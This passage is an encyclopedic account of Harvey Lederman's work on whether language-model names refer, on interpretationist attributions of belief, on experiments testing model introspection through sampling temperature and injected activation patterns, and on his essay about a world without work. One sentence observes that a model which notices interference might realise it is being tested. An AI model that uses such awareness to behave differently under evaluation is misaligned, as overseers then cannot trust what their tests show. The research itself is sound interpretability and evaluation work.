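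Lederman and Mahowald approach the question through simpler programs, such as one that picks single words at random from a body of human text and copies them out. If it prints "Shakespeare", that word refers to the poet, just as it would on a photocopy. Most of the program's strings are gibberish, but it could print "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. The words would then be meaningful but the sentence would not, because nothing in the human text is responsible for the order of the words. They compare such a sentence to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

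Consider a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps no one has ever thought it, but it is meaningful because the words are copies and the program reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it received. Lederman and Mahowald call this causal sensitivity. Their rough test is whether input with a certain feature would reliably lead to output with that feature, and input without it to output without it.

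Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model must be sensitive to intelligibility for its new sentences to have meaning. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of the language. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Modern models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So a new sentence from a chatbot can inherit the meanings of its words from human writers, along with the "glue" that holds them together. An intelligible sentence can still be false, as when a chatbot says that Shakespeare was born in 2023.

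This is an attractive account of how a sentence can be new without having a new source of meaning. But it depends heavily on judgments about cases, and it treats a modern model's words as copies even though the model does not look up particular words in its data and reproduce them. A later article, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, makes a similar objection to the philosopher Steffen Koch's view that models inherit the reference of names from the people who wrote their training text. It argues that training uses that text only as data about which words tend to follow which.

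Lederman and Mahowald could reply that a photocopier reliably copies words even though it responds only to patterns of ink. If that is enough to give a photocopy meaning, a model's text is not meaningless just because the model works with probabilities. But their account of reference covers only proper names. Words like "here" and "that", which depend on the speaker's situation, would need a separate account.

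### Marion Starlight

The second part of the paper is about names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, "played a critical role in the French Revolution", was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had ever called him that, the name had no earlier use from which to inherit its reference.

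In their other, stronger example, someone asks a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name parts of it, and then describe it using those names. Both the names and the things they name are new.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might supply the missing link. One group rates a model's answers during training to steer it towards what humans want. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that this stage is what connects a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without such training also produce apparently meaningful text. They conjecture that these models could do the naming tasks well enough for their new names to have an equal claim to refer.

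Another possibility is that a model's words refer because of what the people who built it intended. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the number refers to that temperature because of its makers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this kind of explanation with the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. A bank's automatic message to "Samuel" refers to only one of them, though no human at the bank had either in mind. Similarly, the article argues, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to produce true answers.

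Lederman and Mahowald had already objected to this approach. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another team builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names. But it is not clear how odd this would be, since Lederman and Mahowald also hold that identical marks in the sand can differ in meaning because of how they came about.

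The user might supply the intention by meaning the new name to refer to whoever best fits the description. Against this, Lederman and Mahowald imagine feeding a model random strings of words, one of which happens to match their prompt. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. But they also say the random prompt would be meaningless, so a bibliotechnist could reasonably doubt that the name in the model's answer refers to anyone.

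The last option, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising, is that the reader gives the text its meaning. A reader, though, would understand "Shakespeare was born in 1564" equally well whether a person or the wind had written it in the sand, and only the person's sentence is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever's theory avoids this problem by assigning the meanings that maximise what the interpreter can come to know, and nobody gains knowledge from marks made by the wind. But suppose a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from it, so the theory seems to imply that the croak is a word of English. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that a reader-based theory needs more work, not that the problem is insoluble.

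### From names to beliefs

When people introduce names, philosophers usually explain it by those people's intentions. On a standard account, due to Saul Kripke, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing. If language models have intentions, the same account covers "Marion Starlight", but it is unclear whether they do.

Lederman and Mahowald turn to interpretationism, a view associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation in this sense makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple wanted to fall" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because no one can tell independently when an apple wants to fall. "She wanted coffee" predicts that she will go to a café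 and will not want more after several cups. Atomic physics might in principle predict her behaviour more accurately, but no one could use it to decide whether to offer her a cup.

Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model then writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The model's training and internal calculations fully explain this, but they are far too complicated to use for everyday predictions. It is much easier to predict what the model will write by supposing that it believes what the user told it. This can work even when the model makes something up. If it writes without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if it contradicted itself about everything, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

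By the same standard, some earlier programs, such as the simple chatbot ELIZA, have no beliefs, even if a person who chats with them comes away convinced that they do. Treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand them. They doubt that models are conscious. They also note that on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs, so having beliefs need not make a system superintelligent.

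The argument depends on several assumptions, including interpretationism, which is controversial. Someone who thinks that beliefs require consciousness or a particular internal structure can accept everything about Lu and still deny that the model believes anything. In the January version, Lederman and Mahowald argued that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that models have these states. In the abstract of the published version, they write only that interpretationists "may hold" that models have them. For a convinced interpretationist, the invented names probably add little, since a model's success at ordinary tasks already supports the same conclusion. They matter more to someone who is undecided about models but sure that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.

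Lederman and Mahowald also assumed that models could do the naming tasks and did not test this systematically. They reported one answer from GPT-4 to the first task and none to the picture task, for which they relied on other researchers' evidence that models could draw and manipulate pictures in code. They also did not check that "Marion Starlight" was absent from the training data as a name for Robespierre. In the January version, they suggested doing so with models trained on controlled collections of text, and said that much more work was needed to establish how reliably models could do the tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so it is now safer to assume that they can do the tasks. But even a perfect score would show only that a model used its invented names consistently and appropriately, not that the names referred.

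A bibliotechnist can therefore accept the results and deny that the new names refer, while agreeing that most of a model's other text has derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald have "some sympathy" with this response, but they say its drawback is that it treats apparently meaningful text as meaningless. They accept this for the writing in the sand and the croaking frog, but "Marion Starlight" is harder to dismiss, because a reader can ask the model further questions about her and get answers that fit Robespierre.

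## Introspection in AI models and a world without work

From 2025, Lederman worked on what introspection would be in an AI model and how to test for it. He had already used introspection to interpret Wang Yangming, who thought that people automatically know whether their own inclinations are good. When Lederman and Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians, they judged the models from outside, by how well one can predict what they write. Another approach is to ask a model about itself. But a chatbot trained on human writing can talk fluently about its inner life whether or not it has access to one, so its answers are useful only if they depend on what is happening inside it.

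### The initiative at Texas

The AI+Human Objectives Initiative, a group of researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, supported two papers that Lederman co-wrote on the subject. The group wants the social impact of advanced AI to fit human goals and values. Its 13 faculty members work in fields ranging from computer science to journalism. They include Dever, Aaronson and Christian Tarsney, who co-wrote *Share the Sugar* with Lederman. Lederman co-leads the initiative with Mahowald and the computer scientist Brad Knox, according to *Cross-Cutting Themes*, a page from Good Systems, the university's AI ethics programme.

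The money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The foundation Good Ventures lists a gift of $885,000 over two years to the university for AI safety research and field-building led by Tarsney and Knox. This is probably the initiative's grant, though the listing does not name the initiative. Wolman (2025), in *Cross-Cutting Edge*, describes the initiative as a two-year project that Knox co-leads as part of a Coefficient Giving grant. Knox told him that it aims to connect academic research with the part of the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism, whose followers try to find out how to do the most good with limited resources.

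### Reading a thermometer

In 2025, Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition of introspection, under which a model introspects whenever it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps to cause the description. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is. A model calculates a probability for each word that might come next, and the higher the temperature, the more often it writes an unlikely word. Comsa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then say, based on that sentence, whether its temperature was high or low, and they counted a correct answer as introspection.

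In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to the lightweight definition with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused her report, so she meets the lightweight definition, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Similarly, a model that guesses its sampling temperature from its own sentence does only what any other reader of the sentence could do. Introspection in AI would be useful because it might let people learn about a model without relying on an outside evaluator.

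Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. A model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could run with the same amount of computation or less. The process need not be perfect. For example, a model would be introspecting if it could read its temperature from its own internal configuration and an outsider would need a great deal of computation to find it there.

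One odd consequence of the definition is that a model could lose the ability to introspect without changing, because somebody had invented a way to examine it that took less computation. The definition is meant for practical use, though, and the model's reports would be less useful once such a test existed. The paper concedes that the definition doesn't fit every intuition about extreme cases.

In June 2025, the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), sometimes specifying that it should be factual or "crazy". The model then had to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Across temperature settings from 0 to 2, the models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three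 of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second test, the team took sentences that the models had written at either a clearly low or a clearly high temperature and asked all four models to guess which. The models saw each sentence and a description of what the prompt had asked for. A model was no better at guessing the temperature for its own sentences than the other models were, and the guesses were no better than chance.

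This is good evidence against the elephant example but weak evidence about introspection in general. Temperature takes effect only when the program picks a word, after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network may contain no trace of the setting for the model to find. Song and colleagues allow that larger or better models might introspect. They cite Felix Binder and colleagues, who found that some models, after extra training, could predict their own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of it could.

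### Injected thoughts

A fairer test would use an internal state that the researchers control and that hasn't yet affected the model's text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, used such a test in 2025. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated it on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. To find a pattern that stands for bread, the researchers record these numbers while the model reads a prompt about bread, then subtract the numbers for neutral prompts. They "inject" the thought by adding a multiple of this pattern at one layer:

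*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the layer's normal activity, *v* is the pattern and *α* is the strength of the injection. Adding the pattern also makes the model more likely to talk about bread, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The prompt told the model that the experimenter could inject thoughts and did so in half the trials. The experimenter then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts, including the 50 from Lindsey's study, at various layers and strengths. They had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, grade the answers. Strong injections often produced gibberish, so they calculated the detection rates from only the intelligible answers.

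| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Detection rate at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Detection rate at the worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Rate of naming the right concept, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in trials without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Neither model reported a thought when the researchers hadn't injected one, though there were too few control trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. Both models were much worse at saying what the thought was. Both models' most common wrong guess was "apple", and "dog" was also frequent. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

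If the models had some access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would probably be related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald found no such connection. They conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is, and then give a default answer. On this hypothesis, the models sometimes answer correctly because injecting the concept of bread pushes them towards talking about bread, at times strongly enough that they say "bread" when they have to name something. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, on which people often make up explanations for mental processes they cannot observe.

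If this is right, it should be possible to change how often a model names the concept without changing detection as much. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" with the injected word, such as "Bread", so that the model seemed to have said it for no reason. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller gains. In another experiment, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Its right guesses came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. This fits the idea that Qwen guesses "apple" unless the injection has time to push it towards the right word.

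A further experiment suggests, less convincingly, that Qwen detects an injection before it identifies the concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, its detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often. This drop was clear only from layer 50 onwards. Stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers with the strongest evidence that Qwen introspects at all.

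### Hands, cows and other models

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this when they asked plain questions to which the answer was obviously no. But when they asked Qwen, in a question resembling the original prompt, whether *another* model had received an injected thought, it said yes at many layers as often as it did about itself. They attribute the answers at those layers to a bias that the prompt creates, not to introspection. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper and now consider that analysis incomplete.

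Qwen was suggestible even at the better layers. At layer 30, with the strongest injection, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these layers it reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it agreed to anything else, so Lederman and Mahowald think it did detect some injections. That inference is reasonable, but a bias towards yes may account for some of the 53.9%, so the figure probably overstates how often Qwen detected an injection.

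On the other hand, the models may detect more than they report. Researchers can use the activity at a given layer to estimate how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" at that point. On trials where the models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as it was without an injection, but it fell again in the late layers. On ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no", an injection lowered the ratio.

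Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) suggest, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald, that models register the content of an injection. They stopped the injection early and found that the model still held information that distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information could persist without the model recognising it, since an injection makes its concept more likely to come up anyway. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it doesn't show that models lack access to the content. Lindsey counted a trial as introspection only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept, and he took no position on whether one mechanism did both.

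Research on other kinds of self-knowledge has had mixed results. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking. Song, Hu and Mahowald found that some smaller models could not introspect about their own knowledge of language.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude tentatively that open models seem able to introspect. It is less clear whether the models meet the stricter 2025 definition of introspection, because the experiments compare a model's reports about itself with its answers to other questions, but not with an outside detector that uses the same amount of computation or less. Someone with access to a model's internal activity might be able to spot a large added pattern with very little computation.

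Reliable introspection could help researchers understand what happens inside a model, but a model that notices interference might also realise that somebody is testing it. On one theory of consciousness, awareness of one's own mental states may be enough for conscious experience. Lederman and Mahowald do not say whether what they found counts as this kind of awareness.

### The end of discovery

Lederman and Mahowald used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop ideas for the 2026 paper and to run and analyse its experiments. The year before, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman asked what would be left for people if machines could do all such work without them. He had sent the essay to major magazines without success, so Aaronson offered to publish it on his own blog. In April 2026, the University of Texas magazine *Life & Letters* reprinted the first part.

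In the essay, Lederman assumes that AI doesn't kill everyone and that machines meet all important human needs. He asks whether the end of human work would still be an irreparable loss.

Lederman first considers discovery, which his upbringing taught him to prize. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen, and Lederman fears that machines may similarly reach the unexplored parts of mathematics and science before people do. In a reply to a reader, he bet that within about two years an AI system could contribute significantly to a publishable mathematics paper, though not with a "giant result".

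Lederman nevertheless rejects the argument that the loss of discovery would be irreparable. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, Fleming's life would be no worse for it, because he would still have saved all those people. Lederman infers that discoveries matter for what they bring about, such as the discoverer's joy or the solution to a practical problem, and not because somebody was the first to make them.

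The example counts against the value of being first, but automation would take away more than that. Fleming worked penicillin out for himself, and people needed him to. If machines made all the discoveries, nobody would be in his position. Lederman next takes up the value of being needed, which the example doesn't address.

### The end of needed work

Lederman thinks that work which meets other people's significant needs is good in itself, whether the worker is a nurse or a banker. He agrees with the pessimists that a world without work would lose something of value, but not that nothing could make up for the loss.

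One of his reasons is that most work is bad. He cites the Chinese "lying flat" movement, which began with a former factory worker who gave up looking for a tolerable job and spent his time reading philosophy. He also thinks there is something narcissistic about regretting the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. People would still have plenty to live for. They could love their families and friends, enjoy better art than any human has made, and try to understand what the machines had discovered. They could also take on what he calls artificial projects, such as running a marathon, in which people choose to face unnecessary obstacles. The idea comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who called such activities games.

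Lederman still feels dread, which he explains by comparing the end of work to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. People there once depended on chestnuts and had separate words for boiled ones and dried ones. The young no longer speak the dialects, and they drive up to the summer pastures too fast to name the places on the way. The old grieve for this, but they don't want to go back to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for something even if the world is better without it.

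Lederman's own grief comes partly from having been trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it. He expects later generations to live well without work that needs doing, but doubts he could change his habits so late. He also fears that the machines' projects would be as far beyond him as human projects are beyond a cockroach, leaving him unable to feel part of a common effort to advance knowledge.

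### Readers' objections

Several readers thought Lederman was worrying about the wrong thing. They expected AI to leave many people struggling for food and shelter while its owners got richer. He agreed that this was more urgent. He said he had written about the best case partly to show that much of the hostility to it is personal grief, and so to help people concentrate on questions such as who gets the benefits.

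Another reader objected that only sheltered academics could be satisfied with a life of games, and that most people need real objectives. Lederman replied that academics are often worse at finding meaning outside work, because they love their jobs. A mathematician wrote that beautiful mathematics inspired him because a human mind had discovered it. Lederman doubted that many mathematicians felt the same, given how much being first matters to them, but admitted that he had only a small sample.

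The philosopher Brian Leiter challenged the essay's use of Karl Marx. Lederman had written that for the young Marx, people fully realise their nature by producing things that others need, so the end of needed work would be a catastrophe. Leiter answered in *On dreading the AI future* (Leiter Reports, 2025) that Marx's ideal was work that people do because they want to, whether or not anyone needs it. He thought Marx would welcome the end of necessary labour, and that the real issue was who controls the machines. Lederman replied that he had in mind Marx's notes on the economist James Mill, where a producer enjoys knowing that his work has satisfied another person's need. Leiter accepted that the passage expresses a view close to Hegel's, but called it implausible and said it played no significant role in Marx's later thought. Lederman's reading of the notes seems right, but his conclusion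 doesn't depend on that reading, because he rejects the pessimism he finds in them.

The most serious difficulty is the care of children. The essay discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents might hand over child-rearing to more patient robots. Lederman was unsure about this, but argued that parents and children could still love each other. A reader named Sarah answered that nobody would take a child away from a disabled parent just because a healthier one might do better, and that the particular relationship matters as well as the result. Lederman said he would like to believe that mothers are irreplaceable, but could not explain why they would be if a machine could also love the child. In another reply, he said he was much less confident about family care than about work, and that losing it might "just be bad". This doubt weakens his answer to the pessimists, because family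 love is one of the main goods he expects to make up for the loss of work.
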